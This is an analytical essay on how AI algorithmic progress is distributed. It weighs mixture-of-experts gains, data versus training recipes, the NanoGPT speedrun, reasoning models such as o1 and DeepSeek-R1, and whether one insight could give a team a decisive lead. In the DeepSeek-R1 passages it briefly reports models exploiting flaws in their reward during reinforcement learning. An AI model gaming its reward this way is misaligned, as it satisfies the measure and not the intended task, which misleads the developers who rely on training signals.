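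Because progress compounds, a ninefold error in the rate would reduce the total from 22,000 to about three. That is less than the 7.9 that Gundlach and colleagues measured directly on tiny models, so the correction is probably too large. Whitfill himself notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their data. But the Epoch AI newsletter, whose author worked on the 22,000-fold estimate, calls the criticism potentially devastating. The criticism is a good reason to give experiments more weight than trends in published results, even though the experiments so far have been small.

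### Mixture-of-experts designs

Gundlach and colleagues assumed a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs without testing it, and that figure now looks too low. An ordinary, or "dense", transformer uses all of its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then have very many parameters without using all of them on each token.

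In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group to measure the benefit of mixture-of-experts. The gain over dense models increased as each token used a smaller fraction of the experts, and as total compute grew. Their fitted law predicted a gain of more than sevenfold at 10^22 FLOPs. To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were used for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. After training on the same trillion tokens, the mixture-of-experts model had a slightly lower loss and had used about a seventh of the compute.

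Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, also found that the advantage widens with model size and training budget. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts the gain in that study at 20-fold at 10^20 FLOPs. Tian and colleagues' figure is lower, even though it is for 100 times as much compute, so the size of the gain is still very uncertain.

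At the smallest scales the gain can disappear. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), mixture-of-experts models that used 10 million parameters per token performed worse than dense models after 200 million tokens, the amount the Chinchilla rule recommends, but better after 4 billion. A lab that ran only the first test would have rejected a design that saves large developers a lot of compute.

Some evidence suggests that the benefit of mixture-of-experts does not grow with scale. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which the benefit shrank as models grew. That study used fixed datasets, which may explain the result, since Tian and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models do best with more data than dense ones. A theoretical analysis, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), identifies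 conditions in which adding experts mainly changes the constants in the scaling law, not the exponents, so the gain would be about the same at every scale. Tian and colleagues' results are the best reason to expect the benefit to grow, because they tested their prediction on a model much larger than most of those they used to derive it.

A larger gain from mixture-of-experts designs would change the decomposition, but not its general shape. The 2.6 for scale-invariant improvements is roughly the product of the assumed factor of two for these designs and the measured 1.33. If the factor were seven instead of two, the total would rise from 3,360 to about 11,800 and the transformer's share would fall from 72% to 63%. But the three largest advances would then account for about 97% of the gain, which makes progress look even lumpier. However, some of the sevenfold gain comes from improvements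 to the design since 2023, so not all of it belongs in a count that ends in that year.

### What the size of one insight can mean

Estimates of the transformer's efficiency gain differ because each uses a different old method, task or amount of compute. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. The larger 2017 transformer beat the best earlier ensemble in English-to-German translation with less than a third of the compute. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of a 352-fold gain compares the transformer with an LSTM at a scale that nobody reached until years later.

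It is also debatable whether the transformer counts as one advance. The comparison with the LSTM includes the effects of residual connections, layer normalisation and everything else that came with the 2017 design. Several of those parts already existed, so someone defending Hanson's view could divide the 352 among them, though there may be no correct way to do this because gains don't simply multiply. The best argument for counting the transformer as a single advance is that the steeper slope seems to come from the design as a whole, while the later refinements Gundlach and colleagues tested hardly changed the slope.

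Judging whether one team could pull ahead requires a narrower measure: how much better the new method is than the best one rivals have, at the amount of compute its discoverer can use. In 2017 the transformer's advantage over Facebook's ConvS2S was a small multiple, and few people could have known that its lead over the LSTM would grow. Training runs are larger today, so a team that found an equally important idea might see most of the gain immediately, but its lead would still depend on what its rivals could use instead. For example, the transformer's gain over the newest recurrent designs is a multiple close to one, which is almost no advantage.

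## Data and small refinements as sources of progress

Nearly all leading language models since 2018 have been transformers, so the switch from the LSTM can't explain why a 2025 model beats a 2019 model that used the same compute. Better training data might explain it, and so might many refinements to the network, the training method and the code. Hanson's view would then fit the years since the transformer better than it fits the transformer itself, provided that none of these improvements was very large.

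### Better data or better models

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that people credit algorithms with gains that mostly come from data. His main example compares Llama 2, from 2023, with Qwen3, from 2025. He considers their architectures practically identical and attributes Qwen3's much greater capability almost entirely to its training data, which includes far more of the mathematics, code and question-answering that benchmarks test. He presents this as an impression from experience and suggests testing it by training old and new designs on both old and new data, with the same compute.

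Patel and Han, in a September 2026 article for the Dwarkesh Podcast, report an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public dataset. The recipes, which specify the network and the training method, run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, consists of text that a trained classifier picked from a scrape of the whole web as likely to improve a model. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset, using 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

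At 10^19 FLOPs, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one gave a gain of 3.7. Measured in doublings, data accounted for about two thirds of the two gains combined.

The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. A simple model in which each recipe and each dataset adds a fixed number of points explained 88% of the variance in scores. The combined compute gain, however, was smaller than the product of the separate gains. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, but when Patel and Han changed both, the gain was about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined refinements to the transformer. One possible reason is that a point on a benchmark can be worth different amounts of compute. Suppose doubling compute adds one point with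 the old data and two points with the new data. A refinement that adds two points is then worth four times the compute with the old data, but only twice the compute with the new.

The experiment was very small. Its largest training run used less than half as much compute as the larger 2017 transformer, and GPT-4 used about two million times as much. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less in big models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Strict filtering could harm a big model by leaving so little text that the model would have to train on the same pages dozens of times.

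Data still matters at a much larger scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites runs in which Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, nearly 5,000 times Patel and Han's largest budget. The average score on ten tasks ranged from 53.2 to 60.1 depending on the dataset, a larger difference than the gain from the architectural change the paper was testing. This comparison doesn't measure progress over time.

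The 3.7-fold gain from recipes is probably too low a measure of what model research achieved. Patel and Han think its main contribution was to make large training runs possible. As runs grow, the signals that adjust the weights can explode or vanish, memory runs out, and training becomes too slow. A technique that prevents a failure that happens only above 10^23 FLOPs, for example, would bring no gain in a test at 10^19 FLOPs.

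The result also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, a dataset that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than OpenWebText in the experiment, probably because the benchmarks mostly test ordinary English prose. Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), doubts that most progress comes from better data. He points out that OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times over, so later developers gained a lot from using more text and repeating it less. He suspects that improving the quality of a fixed amount of text brought only a two- to fourfold gain. Better data also does little to reduce the loss measured on a fixed body of text, so it can't explain much of the 22,000-fold estimate that Ho and colleagues based on loss. Millidge's claim is more plausible for benchmark scores, especially in specialised subjects.

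If Millidge is right, much of the progress came in small pieces. Companies pay doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and they build copies of popular websites for AI systems to practise on. Millidge put the revenue of two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each. A forum commenter on his essay described a pipeline in which developers find a valuable skill that the AI lacks, collect or build data for it, and include that data in the next big training run. Each addition improves a fairly narrow range of abilities, which is close to what Hanson expected when he argued that content would matter more than architecture.

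### Byrnes's five categories

Byrnes thinks the algorithms behind language models have improved much less than people say. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he sorts the improvements into five categories. He wrote the post quickly and has no experience training language models. He raised his estimate of the improvement in the core algorithm from a factor of 3–5 to 10 in response to readers' criticism of the first version.

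| Category | Examples | Byrnes's rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Mixture-of-experts, better optimisers | Probably under 10× since 2018, not counting the well-tuned transformer itself |
| Longer context | Attention that needs less memory for earlier text | Very important, but no figure |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | Faster attention code, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20× over a careless first version, or 3× over one many months later |
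| Data | Expert-written examples, distillation, filtering | Important, but no general figure |
| Changes that efficiency doesn't capture | Learning from human feedback, reasoning, handling images | None |

Byrnes estimates that the core algorithm improves by about 30% a year, while Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months implies nearly a threefold gain each year. Following Gundlach and colleagues, Byrnes attributes most of that difference to the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM.

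He also thinks hardware optimisation can't keep compounding, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. According to a commenter, large training runs achieved 30% of their chips' peak speed for a 2019 system, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024. Engineers did a great deal of work in those years, but much of it went into offsetting the delays from connecting more chips.

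Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small language-model project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026), Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, using 32 of Google's chips for a week. In January 2026, a nanochat model beat GPT-2's average score on 22 benchmarks after three hours of training on eight H100s, at a cost of $73. The cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years, and Karpathy writes that the gains "come from everywhere".

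Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold gain might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisation and 8 from data. Without the hardware, the gain is 100-fold, and data accounts for 45% of it on a log scale. He chose these numbers to show that his account could fit the total and didn't measure them, so they could easily be wrong. Hans Gundlach estimates that hardware became about ten times cheaper per operation between 2019 and 2024, which would leave only a 60-fold gain for everything else.

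Later changes to nanochat make it more plausible that data contributes a lot to progress. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, switching to 8-bit arithmetic cut training time by 4.3%, and processing twice as much text between weight updates cut it by another 5.2%. In March 2026, a switch to Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset cut training time by 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

### Amodei's multipliers

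Dario Amodei gives a much higher estimate in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), guessing that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. As chief executive of Anthropic, he can see unpublished methods. He writes that every leading AI company regularly discovers the "compute multipliers" that together produce this gain: many small ones of about 1.2, some medium ones of about 2 and occasionally a very large one of about 10. He treats reinforcement learning for reasoning separately, as a change in what developers scale up.

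These sizes are compatible with either lumpy or granular progress, because Amodei doesn't say how many multipliers of each size there are. A tenfold multiplier is worth about 13 small ones. If a company found 20 small multipliers, three medium ones and one very large one, and they all combined perfectly, the total gain would be about 3,000-fold. Measured in doublings, the small ones would account for 45% of that gain and the very large one for 29%.

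Byrnes finds the fourfold rate hard to believe. It would compound to about 16,000 over seven years, and even if the rate was lower in the past, he thinks Amodei's description implies a total of at least 3,000. He suspects that some of this is double counting. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their peak speed and then doubles the number of chips. Connecting them is difficult, so utilisation falls to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. The company now does twice as much calculation, but an analyst who credits the new chips with a factor of 2 and the engineers with a factor of 1.5 would get a total of 3.

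Amodei's essay avoids this error, since it says openly that new hardware has the same effect as a better algorithm. The error comes from treating his fourfold annual rate as pure algorithmic progress and then multiplying it by growth in compute. Byrnes's figure of 3,000 may also be too high. Amodei cites an estimate of 1.68-fold a year from 2020 and says the rate has probably risen a lot since. Five years at 1.68 and two at 4 would give about 210. That is still about 20 times what Byrnes allows for the core algorithm, but Byrnes's own figures for optimisation and data in nanochat also multiply to 20, so much of the dispute may be about what to call algorithmic progress.

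### The NanoGPT speedrun

Public data on small improvements is rare, because companies keep theirs secret. The best comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100s. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2, and contestants may not change the training data. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) examines 77 records set by 36 contributors from May 2024 to March 2026. Over that time the record fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

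METR's researcher used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to help rate how original the idea behind each record was. Upgrading a software library counted as shallow, and adapting a known method with some expertise counted as moderate. Deep ideas were novel or applied a method from another area in a non-obvious way. Breakthroughs were new research that others adopted widely, such as Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each grid of weights as a whole. Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster, while deep ideas and breakthroughs accounted for the remaining factor of only about 1.5.

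The gains were quite unequal. According to the times in Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), the contest's record list, the five largest steps among the first 21 records together made training 5.0 times faster. Measured in doublings, that is 47% of the total 31-fold speedup. The other 70 or so steps each made training less than 3% faster on average. But none of the five was dramatic. The largest made training 1.47 times faster and combined four changes. Muon made training only 1.26 times faster when it first appeared, although developers later used it in large models such as Kimi K2.

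Much of the early progress came from applying existing ideas. METR found that ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, while adapted ideas gave 3.0-fold and ideas invented in the contest gave 1.6-fold. Only one of the first 20 records depended on an idea invented in the contest, compared with a third of the later ones. The early pace is therefore a poor guide to how fast a field finds new ideas.

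The record list also leaves out failures. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three students tried about two dozen changes to cut 0.6 seconds from a record of about 82 seconds. Most made training slower or raised the loss. A replacement for an existing part had to beat something skilled people had tuned for months. The students succeeded instead by adding a small correction to attention and letting the network learn how much of it to use.

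Some of the speedrun's tricks probably work only in small models, but most of the improvement seems to have carried over when Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, scaled up the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters. The larger model matched GPT-2 on a language test for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's earlier version. That cut the cost by a factor of 2.5, while the small model was then training about 3.5 times faster than at the start, although cost and speed are different measures.

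### Two opposite lessons

Hanson's supporters can fairly cite the speedrun. Dozens of people contributed, most of the gains came from ordinary ideas, and anyone could copy each record as soon as it appeared. Hans Gundlach nevertheless favours what he calls a "great-algorithms view", because most records in a parallel contest with a larger model brought only modest gains. He expects the biggest gains at the frontier to come from a few changes that help more as models grow, which a contest with a small, fixed model can't detect.

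Byrnes thinks that once people start working on a machine-learning problem, they quickly get close to the best efficiency that their hardware and data allow. The other side of this old debate thinks many algorithmic improvements remain, which take thousands of person-years to find and eventually add up to several orders of magnitude. Byrnes thinks the modest gains since the transformer support his view. If the next paradigm follows the same pattern, its discoverers will soon have nearly all the efficiency it can offer, and there will be no long period of weak, expensive versions. He expects the change to be even more sudden than with language models, because the new systems wouldn't depend on training data and would need so little compute that researchers could run experiments quickly.

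Byrnes associates the first school with Christiano, who nonetheless expects a gradual takeoff. In 2018 Christiano thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and ordinary software of 2017, could nearly match the best AI methods within three years. If ideas come that easily once the hardware exists, the pace of progress depends on hardware and spending, which usually grow fairly steadily. Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff because he thinks the hardware for the next paradigm is already cheap and plentiful. The history of language models is little help in judging that claim about hardware, since they have needed more and more compute.

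It also only weakly supports the idea that a paradigm is soon exhausted. A gain of 30% a year, seven years after the transformer came into use, is slow, but the researchers hadn't run out of improvements. The Chinchilla rule, for instance, came only in 2022. The speedrun record improved 15-fold in under eight months and then stayed near three minutes until July 2025, so at least one observer thought the contest was finished. The record then started falling again, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recounts, and by May 2026 it was 81.2 seconds.

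Byrnes's estimates are compatible with the slower transition that Greenblatt expects. He estimates a tenfold gain from the core algorithm and a 20-fold gain over a careless first version. Together these make a 200-fold gain, which is within a factor of five of the 1,000-fold inefficiency in Greenblatt's example. Byrnes could answer that engineers would find most of the 20-fold gain within months. He doesn't consider the comparison with language models strong evidence either way, and says that image recognition, where efficiency rose 44-fold in the seven years after AlexNet, might give a different picture.

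## Reasoning models of 2024 and 2025

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes gives a low estimate of progress since the transformer, but he leaves out reinforcement learning on checkable answers. This training produces reasoning models and is the best candidate for a large advance since 2017. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024.

### How the training works

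OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1. The fullest public account of the method comes from Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. They first made a simpler version, R1-Zero, from a base model with 671 billion parameters that had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They repeated four steps:

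1. They took 32 questions with known answers, such as competition mathematics problems or programming tasks with test cases.
2. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, giving its reasoning first and then its answer.
3. A program rewarded each attempt for a correct answer and for keeping to the format. It did not judge the reasoning.
4. The training algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the average for its group of 16. It then adjusted the weights to make the tokens in better attempts more probable and the tokens in worse attempts less probable.

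The size of the adjustment depends on a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 attempts fail, they have the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question.

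R1-Zero went through 10,400 rounds of training, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer during training, though nobody taught it to write long ones. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the team started again from the base model, trained it on a few thousand readable examples, and then applied more reinforcement learning. They next trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them correct solutions that an earlier version of the model had produced. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers, but only for its final 400 steps, because longer training led the model to exploit flaws in the reward.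 R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, so nearly all its mathematical ability was already present in R1-Zero.

More thinking time helps because a language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token. A longer solution lets the model do more calculation, reread earlier steps, find mistakes and try another approach. The model in the earlier example, which gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, solves 36% of problems. If rereading lets it fix half its mistakes, it gets each step right 97.5% of the time and its success rate rises to 60%.

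Separate attempts help much less, because they can't build on one another. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main conventional model of 2024, solved 9.3% of AIME problems with one attempt and 13.4% when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts. On a wider set of 2024 competition problems, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens.

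### An insight or an assembly of known parts

Researchers had published the main ingredients well before o1. In chain-of-thought prompting, from 2022, a user asks a model to write out intermediate steps, sometimes just by adding "Let's think step by step". In self-taught reasoning, from the same year, a model writes solutions and then trains on those that reached the right answer. Process supervision rewards each correct step, not just the final answer. Developers were also already using reinforcement learning to make chatbots more helpful.

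Researchers also knew that extra computation at the time of answering could help. Stanford CS224R's *RL for LLMs reasoning* (2026), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of Google's Minerva, whose score on a mathematics test rose from 33.6% to 50.3% when it answered each question many times and the most common answer was used. The gains stopped before 100 attempts per question.

The general aim was also well known. Sequoia Capital's *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer*, an interview with members of the o1 team, describes combining language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning as "a holy grail for many leading AI labs". But nobody outside OpenAI knew which combination would work on a large scale.

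DeepSeek's failed attempts show that this was a real obstacle. Guo and colleagues tried process supervision, but steps were hard to define and to check automatically, and the model could easily exploit the reward. They also tried a search like AlphaGo's, but text allows far more possible continuations than a board game, and they couldn't train a model to evaluate unfinished solutions well enough. Rewarding only the final result worked better than either method. *o1 a technical primer* likewise says o1 has no explicit search procedure, and calls its approach the simplest possible way to add search to a language model.

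o1 mostly combined known techniques. The main discovery was that a simple version of the method keeps improving with more compute, which fits Yudkowsky's expectation that simple designs can have large effects. But the method also needed a base model good enough to solve some hard problems by chance, and building one took years of work by many people, as Hanson would expect.

### Measuring the jump

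The improvement was very large on some tests. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74.4% of the AIME problems with a single attempt, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. o1's rating in programming contests was 1,673, compared with GPT-4o's 808, and it scored 77.3% on difficult science questions, compared with 50.6%. The gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was smaller, from 88.0% to 90.8%. Human judges preferred o1-preview for mathematics and programming but not for some writing tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* also reports only modest scores on ARC-AGI, its set of abstract puzzles.

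Ho and Berg (2025), in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, expressed such gains as equivalent increases in pretraining compute. They fitted a curve relating the GPT models' benchmark scores to pretraining compute, used it to estimate the compute needed to match o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On the science questions, o1's gain was equivalent to about a ninefold increase in compute. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the compute.

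Comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows roughly how much of the gain came from training and how much from extra thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, and the two sources contributed about equally to its improvement. If the total gain was tenfold, each contributed a factor of about 3.2, because the two factors multiply. Training is a one-time cost, but users pay for the extra thinking each time they use it, and it made Claude's output 10 to 20 times longer.

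The tenfold figure is rough. Ho and Berg had to guess which conventional model each reasoning model came from, and they ignored other improvements in pretraining, which could make their estimate too low. Their choice of benchmarks probably raises the estimate, since most have clear answers of the kind that reasoning training rewards. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no gain. Ho and Berg suggest that the advance was plausibly larger than the transformer on these tests. That is reasonable given the earlier 9.6-fold estimate for the transformer, but not given Gundlach and colleagues' 352-fold estimate.

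Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, examined progress over time on four measures:

| Measure | What it tracks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks merged into one scale | Acceleration |
| METR time horizon | Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes half the time | Acceleration |
| Mathematics index | Several mathematics benchmarks | Acceleration |
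| WeirdML | Writing code for unusual machine-learning tasks | No acceleration |

The researchers compared eight curves, from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity on a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data, tested its predictions for the next six months, added another data point and repeated the test. Across the first three measures, two separate straight lines described the data best, one for conventional models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as conventional models.

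Other accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well, so the evidence for faster progress is stronger than the evidence for a sudden jump. The change is also hard to attribute to reasoning training alone, because developers were using more compute per answer and more reinforcement learning over the same few months. Epoch AI therefore regards the division between reasoning and conventional models as imperfect.

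WeirdML might show no acceleration because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers hadn't trained for. But it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably. The other three measures give heavy weight to mathematics and programming, so progress may have sped up less on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically.

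OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a conventional model from early 2025, scored 137.6 on the Epoch index, five points below the full version of o1, which had come out two months earlier. In *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Raschka took the muted response to GPT-4.5 as a sign that larger models and more data were approaching their limits. That conclusion now looks premature, because pretraining improved a great deal in 2026.

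### How soon rivals followed

The first competing reasoning models appeared in November 2024, about ten weeks after o1-preview. Last Week in AI reported that DeepSeek had introduced R1-Lite-Preview, and that Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview beat o1-preview on some tests, including the AIME. The table gives later models' scores and release dates, taken from Epoch AI's index.

| Release | Model | Developer | Score |
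|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | 135.8 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 139.7 |
| 21 January 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 136.2 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 141.8 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.6 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 |

DeepSeek's R1 passed o1-preview a little over four months after o1-preview's release. R1 also matched the full o1 on the AIME, scoring 79.8% to o1's 79.2%, but was three points behind it on the broader index. Google passed o1 in March 2025, three and a half months after o1's release.

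Release dates don't show how far ahead OpenAI was internally. Kellogg (2025), in *What's R1 & Everything Else?*, notes that OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, so it already had a stronger model when Google took the lead among released models. Rumours of an OpenAI project called Q*, which later leaks connected with o1, began in November 2023. If the method was already working then, OpenAI's lead over R1 was closer to 14 months than to four.

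Once DeepSeek published its method and weights, copying became much faster. According to Kellogg, a Hong Kong university replicated R1's results five days after the release. The reinforcement learning was also cheap. Guo and colleagues put the cost at $294,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounted for $202,000, the later stages of R1 for $82,000, and the preparation of examples for $10,000. These figures exclude the base model, which a rival would also need.

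### Hints, distillation and independent discovery

When OpenAI announced o1, it disclosed that the model learned through large-scale reinforcement learning to improve its chain of thought, and that its accuracy rose smoothly with both training compute and thinking time. The announcement also included several complete examples of o1-preview's reasoning. OpenAI did not describe the algorithm, the training questions or the rewards, and it hid the raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive advantage. The most valuable information for a rival laboratory choosing between several approaches was probably that one of them worked.

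DeepSeek had probably made substantial progress on a reasoning model before o1 appeared, because ten weeks is very little time to build one from scratch. It had already published its reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO. According to Ho and Berg, it also built a version of R1 on an older base model and used it to help train DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024.

Distillation is a weaker explanation for R1 itself, though how much DeepSeek took from American models is still in dispute. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in their pretraining data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but they deny adding them deliberately. They also applied their method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before any reasoning model existed for it to learn from. The trained model solved 22.3% of the AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the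 ordinary chat version. The method can therefore work without copying o1, although the trained model performed much worse than R1.

Distillation explains the later spread of reasoning models much better. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's 800,000 examples, without any reinforcement learning. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, while the same base model solved 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of its own reinforcement learning. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 28.9%, three times GPT-4o's score. As *Gemini Thinks Faster* points out, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google also showed users their models' reasoning, so other developers could learn from it as they could not from o1's.

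### Whether the gain depends on scale

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. If a model solves a type of problem in 15% of attempts, about 93% of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one correct answer. The share falls to 15% at a success rate of 1%, and to less than 2% at a success rate of 0.1%. A weak model would therefore learn nothing from most hard questions, which is a good reason to expect larger gains from stronger base models.

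DeepSeek's experience mostly supports this. Guo and colleagues first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which made no meaningful progress on the AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially. But Qwen2-Math-7B also improved with only 7 billion parameters, probably because it was specialised for mathematics. The quality of the base model seems to matter as well as its size.

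Forethought thinks it likely that the gain from reasoning training grows strongly with scale, but says no study has measured this cleanly. Reasoning training comes after many choices about data and pretraining, each of which could affect the result. The most valuable benefit may be on unfamiliar kinds of tasks, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that. A full measurement would also have to vary thinking time separately from training compute, because the two can partly replace each other.

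Developers have at least increased reasoning compute quickly. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* describes a tenfold increase between o1 and o3. It warned that if reasoning compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs within about a year. Growth would then be limited to about fourfold a year, and progress might slow. Progress on the Epoch index was still close to a straight line in June 2026.

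### Size, continuity and concentration

A tenfold gain is large for a single advance. Ho and colleagues estimated that improvements in earlier algorithms halved the compute needed every eight months, and at that rate a tenfold gain would take a little over two years. The part of the gain that comes from training would take about 13 months. Reasoning models are therefore good evidence that AI still produces large single advances, at least in subjects with checkable answers.

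The advance looks much more continuous on a broad measure. According to Epoch AI, the best scores on its index rose by 6 points a year for conventional models and 14 for reasoning models. When o1-preview came out, the two fitted lines were 4.7 points apart, equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate, whereas AI Impacts counted only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress. By June 2026 the reasoning models were about 19 points above the older trend, so the initial jump accounts for only a quarter of the difference. The rest came from faster growth afterwards, to which many companies and many other improvements contributed.

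At least four other companies had reasoning models within six months, so concentration stayed low. OpenAI kept important details secret, but several rivals had strong base models, knew the ingredients and could afford the training. However, faster progress made each month of OpenAI's lead worth more. At 14 points a year, the four months between o1-preview and R1 are worth about five points, which would have taken ten months to gain at the older rate.

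## Why an insight alone may not give one team a decisive lead

A better algorithm multiplies what computing power can do, so it is worth most to the developer with the most compute. Economists call two things complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. If insight and compute are complements, a small team might find a brilliant idea but lack the compute to build the best AI with it, while a larger rival that learned the idea could build that AI.

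### A worked example

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* combines training compute and improvements in methods into one number, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the methods' compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a small team can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOPs and finds a method with a tenfold gain, bringing its effective compute to 10^26. A large company with 2 × 10^26 FLOPs and only the old method is still ahead by a factor of two. Once the company copies the new method, its effective compute rises to 2 × 10^27, 20 times the small team's.

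The small team has one-twentieth of the company's compute, so it needs more than a 20-fold gain to lead at all. A 100-fold gain would put it ahead by a factor of five, but once the company copied the method, the team would again be behind by a factor of 20. The size of the gain wouldn't matter then, because both sides would have it. To stay ahead, the team would have to overtake the company in compute before the company finishes copying the method.

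Suppose the small team's discovery attracts enough investment for the team to increase its compute tenfold each year, while the company increases its own fourfold. The table gives the team's effective compute as a multiple of the company's.

| Time the company takes to copy | Just before copying, tenfold insight | Just before copying, 100-fold insight | Just after copying, either insight |
|---|---|---|---|
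| 6 months | 0.8× | 8× | 0.08× |
| 1 year | 1.3× | 13× | 0.13× |
| 2 years | 3× | 31× | 0.3× |
| 4 years | 20× | 195× | 2× |

Even with these generous assumptions about investment, the small team keeps its lead only if copying takes more than about 3.3 years. Rivals took months to follow OpenAI's first reasoning model. Copying can't be instant, though. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a company that immediately understood a new method would still have to train a new model, which might take three months.

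A series of insights, which Yudkowsky's argument requires, would help the small team more than one big one. If the team made a tenfold discovery every year and each took two years to copy, it would always have two that the company lacked. That 100-fold advantage in methods would outweigh a 20-fold disadvantage in compute for as long as the discoveries continued. But a tenfold gain is about as large as the gain from the step to reasoning models, so one every year is a lot to expect from a small team.

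The example also assumes the same gain at every scale. If the gain grew with compute as steeply as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM appears to, the company's 20-fold advantage in compute would become a 54-fold advantage in effective compute once it copied the insight.

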